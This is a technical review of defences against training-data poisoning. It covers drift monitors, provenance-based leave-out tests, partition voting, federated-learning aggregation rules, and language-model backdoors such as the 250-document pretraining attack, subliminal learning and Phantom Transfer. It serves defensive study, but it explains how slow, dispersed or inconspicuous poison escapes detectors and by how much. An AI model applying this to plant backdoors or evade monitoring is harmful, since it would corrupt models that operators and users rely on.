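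Helm and colleagues prove a version of this result under simplifying assumptions. An attacker with enough malicious agents can shift the group by any amount below a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate arbitrarily close to its usual level. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem. With a moving reference, it can miss changes that stay below its allowance, and with a fixed reference, it also accumulates changes from legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues suggest running two kinds of monitor together, because an attack schedule that evades one may not evade the other.

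They also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. This is plausible for monitors that see only the group's own past behaviour, but an operator often has other information. In this experiment, 40 questions had fixed answers, so someone who knew the answers could have tested the agents on those questions and measured any decline, however slow.

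### Anchors, limits, delays and snapshots

A *fixed anchor* is a reference that doesn't move with the data. An operator could let the detector's mean adapt, but only within a set distance of a mean calculated on checked data. An attacker can then shift the mean by that distance but no further, however long the attack takes. Legitimate drift eventually reaches the limit too, which is the problem Helm and colleagues found with a fixed reference. Someone then has to decide whether to move the anchor, and moving it after an undetected attack lets the attacker shift the mean further.

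Comparing sources is most useful for deciding whether to move the anchor. If data from all five suppliers has shifted together, the operator has a reason to move it after ruling out a shared fault. If only supplier C's data has shifted, the anchor should stay put until someone has read a sample of C's messages.

A *limit on change per period*, such as gradient clipping, restricts how far one day's or week's data can move the model. These limits work well against sudden damage, as the CIFAR-10 results show, but they only slow a patient attacker. If the operator lets C's baseline move by up to 0.5 percentage points a week, C's rise of 0.2 points never reaches the limit. A cap on the total gap between C's spam rate and the average of the other suppliers works better, because C can't get past it by moving slowly.

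*Delayed acceptance* means storing new data for some time before training on it. This gives slower detectors time to work, though it detects nothing itself. The CUSUM on C's spam rate raises an alarm in week 7, after 112 extra spam labels. If the operator holds all labels back for four weeks, only 24 of those have reached the filter by then, and with a delay of eight weeks, none have. A delay should also make accumulative poisoning harder, because the attacker can no longer adapt each batch to the model that will learn from it. But the model is always out of date by the length of the delay, which is a serious problem for malware detection and a smaller one for predicting loan defaults.

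The waiting period is also more useful with several sources. If C's staff really have found a new kind of fraud, the other suppliers may start to see it within a few weeks, and their data will then support C's labels. If their data still conflict with C's labels when the period ends, the operator can extend it for C alone.

*Old model snapshots* let an operator compare the current model with one from before a suspected attack, and restore the older one if needed. Memorization Discrepancy uses a snapshot to examine single items. A snapshot helps only if it predates the poison, so an operator facing a year-long attack needs one more than a year old. By then, much of the difference between the two models will come from honest drift. Other sources help less here, though the operator can check whether the models disagree mainly on C's items or on items from all sources. Operators can also train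 separate models on different periods and combine their votes, so that one bad period affects only some of the votes.

Other sources strengthen these defences only if the attacker can't reach them. In the first water-plant study, adding related signals stopped the poisoning because the attacker could falsify only one sensor. In the second study, Kravchik and colleagues warn that extra sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, since related sensors usually share a location and physical protection, and often a manufacturer. Suppliers that share a subcontractor have the same weakness.

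## Comparing models trained on different partitions

Comparing the current model with an old snapshot shows how it has changed over time. An operator can also train models on different partitions and compare their predictions to find out how each supplier's data affects the model. Like discrepancy, this kind of comparison shows only differences in the data that affect a model. The drawback is that each comparison needs at least one extra training run.

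### Leaving out one item

*Reject on Negative Impact* (RONI) is an early sanitization method that discards a training item if it lowers the model's accuracy. Blaine Nelson and colleagues developed it for spam filters. The operator trains one model with the item and one without it, then compares their accuracy on a trusted sample.

A single item rarely has a measurable effect. On a trusted sample of 500 messages, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.2 percentage points, and one training message among 10,000 usually won't change any predictions. RONI is also slow because it needs at least one training run per item. If training the spam filter takes a minute, checking one week's 10,000 messages takes about a week.

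### Leaving out everything with the same provenance

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group the data by a provenance feature, such as the device, user account or software version, and test each group as a whole. Poisoned items are likely to fall in the same groups, because an attacker can usually take over only some of the devices or accounts. The operator trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except one group. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted sample, the operator removes that group before testing the next.

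A group of data has a larger effect on the model than a single item. The number of training runs depends on the number of groups, so an operator with five suppliers needs only a handful of runs. The method assumes that attackers can't forge the provenance records.

Baracaldo and colleagues compared the method with an improved version of RONI. One experiment used artificial data with two features and two classes. The attack flipped the labels of some items and moved them closer to the other class. The table gives the accuracy when each device contributed 50 items, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

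| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Provenance groups | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Grouping helped most when the attack was large. With 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because the rule removes a group if leaving it out raises accuracy by any amount. Leaving out an honest group can also raise accuracy slightly by chance, and each mistaken removal discards all of a device's data. An operator could reduce these mistakes by first leaving out random groups of the same size to see how much accuracy varies when nothing is wrong.

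The trusted samples were large relative to the training sets. With 1,000 training items, the method needed at least 120 trusted items to improve on no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. In a second experiment, on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 4, it came close to perfect detection with 150 trusted images, more than the 120 in the training set. An operator with that many trusted items might do just as well by training on them alone, but the researchers didn't compare the method with that option.

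Every compromised device in these experiments sent only poisoned items. Supplier C, by contrast, gives false labels to at most 3% of its messages in week 15, or 60 of the 10,000 messages from all suppliers that week. If the false labels all concern one competitor whose mail makes up 1% of all messages, a random trusted sample of 500 contains only about five messages from that competitor. Leaving out C could then raise accuracy on that sample by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

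Leaving out one group at a time can also fail when two groups contain the same poison. Suppose honest suppliers deliver 800 correctly labelled messages from a bank, while C and D each deliver 900 similar messages labelled "spam". If the operator leaves out only one of them, the other's 900 false labels still outnumber the 800 correct ones, so the filter keeps blocking the bank. The operator would see the improvement only by leaving out both, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of suppliers. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

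### Leaving out a group without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version for operators with no trusted sample. The operator randomly assigns half of each group's items to training and half to evaluation. To test a group, the operator trains one model on the whole training half and another on that half without the group's items, then compares how well they predict the labels of the other groups' evaluation items. Like other comparisons between sources, this works only if most of those items are unpoisoned.

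A small simulation shows why the group has to be removed from the evaluation half too. It had 200 honest items with a single feature x, where the label 1 is more likely than 0 if x is positive, and 30 poisoned items with positive x and the label 0. The model trained with the poison placed the boundary between the classes at 2.84 instead of near 0, while the model trained without it placed the boundary at −0.20. But when the poison stayed in the evaluation data, the model trained without it had an accuracy of only 78%, compared with 82% for the other model, because it disagreed with the poisoned labels. Its accuracy was 93% once the poison was removed from the evaluation data as well.

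They compare this 93% with the earlier 82%, which seems to come from the full evaluation set. If so, part of the rise comes from an easier test. The simulation illustrates the idea well, but it is the only test of this version, so there is little evidence of how well this version would work on real data.

The result depends on knowing which items in the two halves came from the same source. Without that information, the operator couldn't tell which evaluation items to remove along with a suspect group.

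### Voting

An operator can train many models and combine their predictions by vote instead of looking for the bad group. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, splits the training data into parts that don't overlap and trains one model on each part. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part, typically using a hash (a number computed from the item's content). Adding an item therefore affects only one model.

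Suppose a message filter has three folders, and 50 models vote on where a message belongs. The first folder gets 35 votes, the second 14 and the third 1. An attacker who added ten items to the training data could have changed at most ten votes. Even if all ten had moved from the first folder to the second, the first would still have won, 25 to 24. With eleven items, the attacker could have made the second folder win, 25 to 24.

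In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is safe against r added items as long as

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2

This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned items look like, so making them look normal doesn't help the attacker. It requires training to be deterministic, so that the same data always produces the same model. The method also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

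### Splitting at random or by source

A hash spreads each supplier's items over all 50 models. This works well against an attacker who can add only a few items, but it gives little protection against a corrupt supplier. Supplier C's 60 false labels in week 15 would reach about 35 of the 50 models. One false label will rarely change a model's vote, but the guarantee has to hold even if it does, and 60 items are far more than the ten it can cover.

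If the operator trains one model per supplier instead, all of C's false labels affect only one model, whether there are 60 or 60,000. Two corrupt suppliers can't overturn a unanimous vote of five models, and one can't overturn a vote of four to one. Training separate models also protects the competitor whose messages C is mislabelling. The tests described so far can easily miss such an attack because it hardly changes any average, but the other four models never learned from C's labels and can still let the messages through.

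With only five votes, however, changing one can reverse a three-to-two result, so a vote that close has no guarantee. Honest suppliers with different customers can cause such splits because their models disagree. If C's staff are the only ones who recognise a new kind of fraud, the other four models will outvote the one trained on C's data. An operator with thousands of sources can combine the two approaches by assigning whole sources to 50 groups and training a model on each group. Each model then learns from many sources, and a corrupt source affects only one vote.

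### Splitting by time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, split the data by date. They argue that it is often unrealistic to assume a limit on the number of poisoned items, because someone who can post one item online can usually post thousands. But an attacker who starts in June usually can't backdate an item to March. Their definitions also allow for the possibility that an attacker delays an honest item by blocking it and reposting it later.

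They describe an attack by two lengths of time. If t_first and t_last are the dates of the first and last items that the attacker adds or removes, and t_end is when data collection ends, then

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

If it is December and an attacker poisoned the data from March to May, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three months.

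Their defence, *temporal aggregation*, trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods, and the k newest models vote. With n = 1 and k = 24, for example, each model learns from one month of data and the vote covers two years. If all 24 models agree, an attack that began in the last 11 months can't have changed the answer, however many items it poisoned, because the 13 older models would still outvote the newer ones.

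An attack that lasts τ periods affects up to τ + n − 1 models, since each period's data goes into n models. With n = 12, one month of poisoned data reaches 12 of the 24 models, enough to force a tie. Short training periods therefore give more protection, as long as one period contains enough data to train a useful model.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models predicted which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They were tested on each of the last 35 months after training only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was 54.1% accurate, and using 24 models trained on one month each was only slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, the prediction was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Guarantees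 based on an attack's duration are harder to make because the attack could have occurred at any point in the 24 months.

The method requires little extra training for an operator who already retrains every month, since the older models can stay in use. It also suits the case of supplier C, because after 15 weeks C's false labels have reached at most five of the 24 monthly models, leaving at least 19 clean. But gradual attacks are the kind most likely to last. If C's drift continues for more than a year, most of the models will have been trained on it and the guarantee will no longer hold.

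Voting delays real changes in the same way. If a new kind of spam appears and every older model misses it, the newer models take 13 months to outvote the older ones. Some headline categories changed quickly. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, the model trained on 12 months did better, at 62% compared with 52% for the one-month model.

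### A safe answer doesn't identify the culprit

A vote of 35 to 14 guarantees that ten added items couldn't have changed the answer. It doesn't show whether anyone added poison, because the 14 models that disagreed may be wrong for other reasons. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. On the headlines, even the best single-model setting was wrong almost half of the time.

Leaving out groups of data can identify a supplier for the operator to investigate, but a group that passes this test may still contain poison. Splitting the data by source shows the operator which supplier's model disagrees with the rest, though that model may be the one that is right.

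After an incident, an operator can also apply Wang and Feizi's calculation to the votes on a suspicious answer to find the latest date an attack could have started and still changed that answer. If that date was nine months ago, last month's delivery can't be the only cause.

### When the operator can't see the data

Federated learning makes most of these comparisons impossible. Clients keep their data, train a copy of the shared model on it, and send the server only an *update*, a long list of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. Without access to the data, the server can't compare spam rates, search for false labels or leave out messages with a certain provenance.

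Attackers also have more freedom, because a client can either train normally on poisoned data (data poisoning) or skip training and send arbitrary updates (model poisoning). The standard method of combining updates is to average them, so a single client can ruin the shared model by sending a huge update.

The server can replace the average with the median of each number in the updates, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. *Krum* instead uses a single update. If there are n clients and at most f are malicious, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. These rules all depend on honest updates being similar.

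### Honest clients with unusual data

Honest updates often differ because the clients' data differs. Suppose clients are training a model to recognise handwritten digits, and one client has only images of the digit 7. Its update pushes the model towards answering "7". A malicious client that labels every image "7" pushes the model in much the same direction. The server can't look at the images to see which client is honest.

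Excluding every client with an unusual update harms people whose data is rare, and it still may not stop an attacker. In the *Min-Max* attack, the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker can therefore submit a more extreme update when the honest updates differ more.

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, try to avoid this by comparing each client with its own past. They expect an honest client's updates to keep pointing in roughly the direction that suits its data, and the updates of an attacker who recalculates the best attack each round to change direction more. KeTS lowers a client's trust score when its update differs from its previous one in direction or size, and sets the score to zero if the two point in opposing directions. They report that KeTS beat the best existing defence in their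 tests by more than 9% to 24% on average, depending on the data set.

Like any method that compares a source with its own baseline, this one can miss a client that sends the same kind of harmful update from the first round, because that client looks consistent. The researchers propose an extension for such attacks, including sign-flipping, in which a client reverses the direction of its honest update every time.

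Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that existing detectors flag many honest clients. In their method, SafeFL, the server generates artificial test data from the sequence of past shared models, then runs each client's model on this data and looks for unusually high losses. One version accepts only clients whose loss is below the median. This flags about half of the clients even when all of them are honest, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding false accusations. The other version groups clients with similar losses, so it doesn't flag a fixed share of them. SafeFL assumes that the largest cluster of updates is honest when it chooses which past models to use, so it still needs an honest majority.

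### Attacks spread over many rounds

A server that checks each round separately can miss a small push that always goes in the same direction. Suppose chance moves the combined update by about 1 unit per round, while an attacker adds 0.1 units. Random movements partly cancel, so after T rounds they add up to about √T units, while the attack adds up to 0.1T. After 100 rounds, both have moved the model by about 10 units. After 900 rounds, chance has moved it by about 30 units and the attack by 90.

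In *A Little Is Enough*, one of the standard attacks, malicious clients shift each number in their updates by a limited multiple of its standard deviation among honest clients. A server that uses the median or Krum may accept these updates every time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, credit Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) with showing that an aggregation rule needs information from earlier rounds to defend against such attacks.

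Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Clients send a running average of their recent updates, which varies less by chance and so leaves an attacker less room to hide. The server then starts from the previous round's combined update v and limits how far each client can move it:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is the update that client i sends, and τ is the limit. An update within distance τ of v counts fully, and one further away can move the result by only τ/n. This rule is called *centred clipping*. Like CUSUM, it depends on combining information over time, but it limits the damage without trying to identify the attacker.

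### A benchmark of 17 defences

Researchers often test a new defence against only a few attacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used two training methods and gave the clients either similar or different mixes of images, making 2,040 combinations.

The table shows part of the results for handwritten digits, with updates combined after every local training step. Each figure is the shared model's accuracy, averaged over the model-poisoning attacks. Without an attack, the average accuracy over all defences was 97% with similar data and 94% with different data. FLAME here is a defence for federated learning, unrelated to the drift study of the same name.

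| Defence | How it works | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | no defence | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Krum | uses the most central update | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Centred clipping | limits movement from the last round | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Median | takes the median of each number | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | clusters by direction, limits size, adds noise | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| DnC | removes outliers along the main direction of variation | 95.1% | 66.1% |
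| FLTrust | compares direction with an update from trusted data | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Several defences worked well when clients had similar data, but of these seven, only FLTrust still worked well when the data differed. Under the Min-Max attack, accuracy averaged over all defences was 87% with similar data and 28% with different data.

FLTrust has the advantage of a small clean data set on the server, which in the benchmark came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Gangwal and colleagues argue that FLTrust does much worse when the two distributions differ strongly. Its good result therefore depends on a trusted sample that represents the clients' data, which is hard to collect if the server can't see that data.

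Centred clipping did hardly better than a plain average on this benchmark, which shows that adding memory to a rule isn't enough. The result doesn't refute the argument for memory, because the benchmark also includes many attacks that don't rely on small, repeated pushes, and the result may depend on the limit τ.

No defence was best against every type of attack. On the photographs, backdoors and other targeted attacks succeeded 58% of the time with a plain average. Krum reduced this to 9% and FLAME to 18%, but FLTrust only to 46%. Against model poisoning on the digits, however, Krum's accuracy averaged 58% over all four settings, slightly below the 62% with no defence. A defence chosen for its results against one kind of attack can therefore protect poorly against the other.

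Some defenses also become less effective as the share of malicious clients grows. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 48%, accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but only by about one point with FLTrust and DnC.

These averages probably overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker. Random noise and sign-flipping were among the most damaging attacks overall, mainly because some defences can't handle even these. An attacker who knows the server's defence would choose the attack that works best against it, regardless of that attack's average effect on the 17 defences.

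### Monitoring the trend in each client's loss

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a much simpler signal. Along with its update, each client reports its average training loss ℓ. The server calculates the relative change since the previous round:

Δ(t) = |ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)| / (ℓ(t−1) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training.

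A flagged client keeps taking part, but its updates get a lower weight for a fixed number of rounds. If nothing unusual happens in that time, its full weight returns. This stops an attacker from regaining influence by behaving well for a single round.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with five clients that had different data. One client was malicious and reported false losses. After 20 rounds, the shared model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% when using a plain average.

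The method needs no trusted data or clients known to be honest, but it relies on the losses that clients report, including the attacker's. A client could send a harmful update with a smoothly falling loss, and the check would not detect it. A plain average doesn't use the reported losses, so false reports alone shouldn't have reduced its accuracy to 41% in the experiment. The malicious client presumably did something else as well, but Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain what.

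The method is also poorly suited to gradual attacks, because it compares each loss only with the previous one. The memory records past alarms, but it doesn't add up small changes that never caused one.

### Clients that are honest in some rounds

A server that gives clients trust scores gives attackers a reason to behave well until they earn a high score and then attack. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against malicious clients that decide separately in each round whether to send poisoned updates. The share of poisoned updates can then be zero in one round and more than half in the next, so a rule that removes a fixed share will often remove too many or too few.

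EnCAgg doesn't need an honest majority, but the server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round it goes through these steps:

- It reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most.
- It sets a radius from the distances between the known honest clients, choosing one of the shorter distances.
- It groups updates that are linked by short distances, and identifies the honest group with the help of the known clients.
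- It removes the other groups, as well as members of the honest group that are too far from every known honest client.
- It places artificial points around the edge of the honest group, then groups the updates again, so that isolated honest updates nearby can join.
- It averages the real updates in the final group.

The limit on distance from known clients is meant to stop a chain attack, in which malicious updates form a line of short steps leading away from the honest group. A small neural network, which the server trains over successive rounds, generates the artificial points. In a test on news recommendations, removing these points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, while removing the reduction to two numbers lowered it by about 0.7.

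The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the A Little Is Enough attack. The percentages at the top are the share of malicious clients, each of which could also send honest updates. The FLGuardian defence divides updates into two groups and trusts the larger one.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
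| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

With few attackers, EnCAgg was only slightly better than FLGuardian. Its advantage is large when most clients are malicious, which is where knowing some honest clients helps most. But a server that knows some honest clients could also average their updates and ignore everyone else's. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared EnCAgg with seven other methods, but not with this one. That comparison would show how much EnCAgg gains from using other honest clients beyond the ones it already knew.

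They also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the rule and can see the honest updates. This attacker keeps the two numbers that EnCAgg examines close to those of an honest client and puts the harmful change in the directions that the reduction discards. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg still had 94.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust, the next best method. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack design, and the attack was weaker than some of the others, since a plain average still had 73.1% accuracy under it.

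EnCAgg keeps no record of individual clients, so an attacker can't build up trust by behaving well in some rounds. This also means it can't detect that one client's small deviations always point the same way. The results for A Little Is Enough suggest that it filters out some attacks of this kind within each round, but deviations small enough to stay within the radius could still add up. A server could keep a running total of each client's deviations alongside EnCAgg and use it only to decide which clients to investigate, without giving more trust to clients with low totals.

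The known honest clients are also an obvious target because they determine both the radius and which group counts as honest. An attacker who takes over one of them can influence the filter. If the known honest clients have data similar to each other's but different from the remaining clients', the radius will be too small and the server may discard honest updates from everyone else.

### Encrypted updates

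All these defences need each client's update or, for loss monitoring, its reported loss. Updates can reveal private information about a client's data, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Krum, FLTrust and EnCAgg then can't compare individual clients in the usual way. Bhaskar and colleagues cite FedGT, which uses group testing to look for malicious clients under secure aggregation. The server checks the combined result of each of several overlapping groups and suspects any client that belongs to every bad group. Smaller groups make the attacker easier to find, but they also let the server learn more about each client.

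## Poison too small to shift a partition

Most of the comparisons described so far work only if poison changes a measurable property of a whole partition, such as its spam rate or the accuracy of a model trained on it. Some attacks need so few items that these figures barely change. Others use items that look harmless to anyone who reads them.

### 250 documents

A large language model first learns from a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the model. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The 2025 study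 was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times, producing 72 models.

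The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough for any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

These runs don't fully separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share, because the models grew along with the amount of text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. At a fixed model size, the amount of text varied only fourfold. The fine-tuning experiments, which trained finished models further, separate the two effects more clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to respond to a trigger in German more than 80% of the time once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned items, whether the total was 1,000 items or 100,000.

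In similar tests on a Llama model, poison worked best when the researchers spread it evenly through the fine-tuning data, and mostly failed when it all came at the beginning. Spreading poison out to avoid notice may therefore not weaken an attack.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder goals such as bypassing safety guardrails. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In one test, 50 to 100 extra examples greatly reduced the German-switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does couldn't target it so precisely.

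### A shift of 0.025%

In a partition of one million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025%. Suppose 10% of clean documents have some feature and all the poisoned ones do. The table compares the largest effect the poison can have with the effect needed to trigger an alarm, for a single test at the 5% level against a clean reference of the same size.

| Measure | Largest effect of 250 documents | Needed for an alarm |
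|---|---|---|
| Change in the feature's rate | 0.02 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |
| KS statistic | 0.00025 | 0.0019 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that tells the partitions apart | 50.006% | 50.06% |

Recognising every poisoned document and guessing on the rest, as the classifier in the last row does, isn't enough to detect the shift. MMD² is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so diluting the poison to 0.025% divides MMD² by 16 million. If losses range from 0 to 1, discrepancy can't exceed 0.00025.

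Accumulating evidence over time doesn't help much. The spam filter's five suppliers take 100 weeks to deliver a million messages. If an attacker adds 250 false spam labels to supplier C's data over that period, C's rate rises by less than a fifth of a standard error, well below CUSUM's allowance of half a standard error.

Smaller partitions can make the poison detectable. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 10,000 documents in total, they would be 2.5% of its partition, and the same feature would give a z-score of about 7. An attacker can avoid this by placing one document on each of 250 websites. Spreading the documents this way could also defeat voting between models trained on different groups of sources, since the poison could reach every group.

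A test aimed at the poison itself would do much better. If the trigger is an invented word that never occurs in the reference, 250 occurrences are overwhelming evidence of a difference, even after correcting for tests on millions of words. The operator would still have to distinguish the trigger from the new names and product codes in a million web documents, and an attacker could build a trigger from common words. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poison should also be easy to spot, because a filter can score how predictable each document is. They warn, however, that such filters may flag harmless text, because real data is full of oddities.

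### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and examines when it works. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal, even though its training data contains no mention of cats.

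Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When a student based on the Qwen model had Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, it mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 9% before training. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both, the figure reached 98%. When the testing prompt was empty, the figure was at most 13% with either training prompt.

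They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That fits most of their tests on open models, but Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed. An artifact of LoRA could still matter in practice, since many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA.

### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) overcame this by replacing the numbers with short answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term. They told the teacher to keep its answers brief and to love a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or that another language model flagged as showing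 any fondness for it.

The remaining answers looked like plain, concise text, but students from several model families still began to name the target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. Students trained on clean answers almost never did.

The researchers then tried to filter out the poison. One filter was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked. Another defence had a language model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on answers from a different model, Gemma-3.

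| Training data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filtered by an informed language model | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Neither the informed filter nor one based on unusual word frequencies flagged more than 6% of the poisoned items, about the same share that similar filters flagged in clean data. Yet less informed versions of both filters caught every poisoned item in an older attack that used an odd trigger word.

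Draganov and colleagues call the reductions in the attack's success marginal. That is fair for the informed filter, especially since each figure is based on only 50 questions. But it understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the Stalin figure by three quarters and, in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, lowered the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%.

Phantom Transfer needs far more poison than Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which triggers gibberish. Phantom Transfer's main training sets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, success depended on the poisoned share. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The poison is inconspicuous but must make up a large share of the data. The gibberish backdoor needs little poison but is conspicuous, so neither study shows an attack that is both rare and inconspicuous.

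Comparing partitions may work when a large share of the data is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell clean answers and four kinds of poisoned answers apart. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Used as a filter, it stopped only the Stalin attack. But across 1,000 answers, a gap of ten percentage points is about eight standard errors, which is strong evidence that the partitions differ, although most of the gap may come from the Stalin data.

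An operator would find it hard to use that evidence. The classifier had clean answers from the same teacher for comparison, which a real operator wouldn't have. Data from two honest suppliers who use different language models probably differs more than these partitions did, so a difference in style wouldn't point to poison.

### Checking items against clean data

Another approach is to test single inputs. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, train one model on data known to be clean and another on suspect data. For an input x and each possible label y, they calculate a p-value under each model, which is the share of comparison items that look at least as odd as x would with that label. They then compute

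p(x) = max over y of min(p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y))

and flag x if the result is at most ε. A flag means that no label is plausible under both models. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the suspect data so that military jets with a small coloured patch count as airliners. For a picture of such a jet, only "military jet" is plausible under the clean model and only "airliner" under the suspect one, so the test flags it.

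The researchers prove that if the two data sets were independent samples and the order of items didn't matter, the probability of a flag would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% for ε = 5%. An effective attack always causes a flag. They define an attack as effective at an input when the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the suspect model and is implausible under the clean model, so much of the theorem follows directly from the definition.

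In one experiment at ε = 5%, small patches were added to some of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and the model was tested on 500 new images with the patch and 500 without it.

| Share of training images poisoned | Attack succeeded | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

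The test works well when the poisoned share is too small for the partition comparisons above, because it depends on what the model learned. However, it needs inputs that contain the trigger, and these error rates are for new images, not poisoned items in the training set. An operator could use it to check inputs while a model is in service.

The theorem also wouldn't cover the 250 documents. It requires a fixed list of labels, which free text doesn't have, and Esfandiari and colleagues consider only attackers who alter existing items, not those who add new ones, for example by publishing web pages. The clean data in the experiment was the same training set before it was poisoned. An operator who still has that clean copy could train on it, so the method best suits checking whether someone has tampered with a data set that used to be clean.

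### Tracing poison after the harm

If a model's misbehaviour reveals the trigger, an operator who kept the training data can search for it and easily find 250 poisoned documents among a million. Provenance records show which websites or accounts supplied them, so the operator can check what else came from there. The search requires stored copies, since the pages behind a list of links may have changed.

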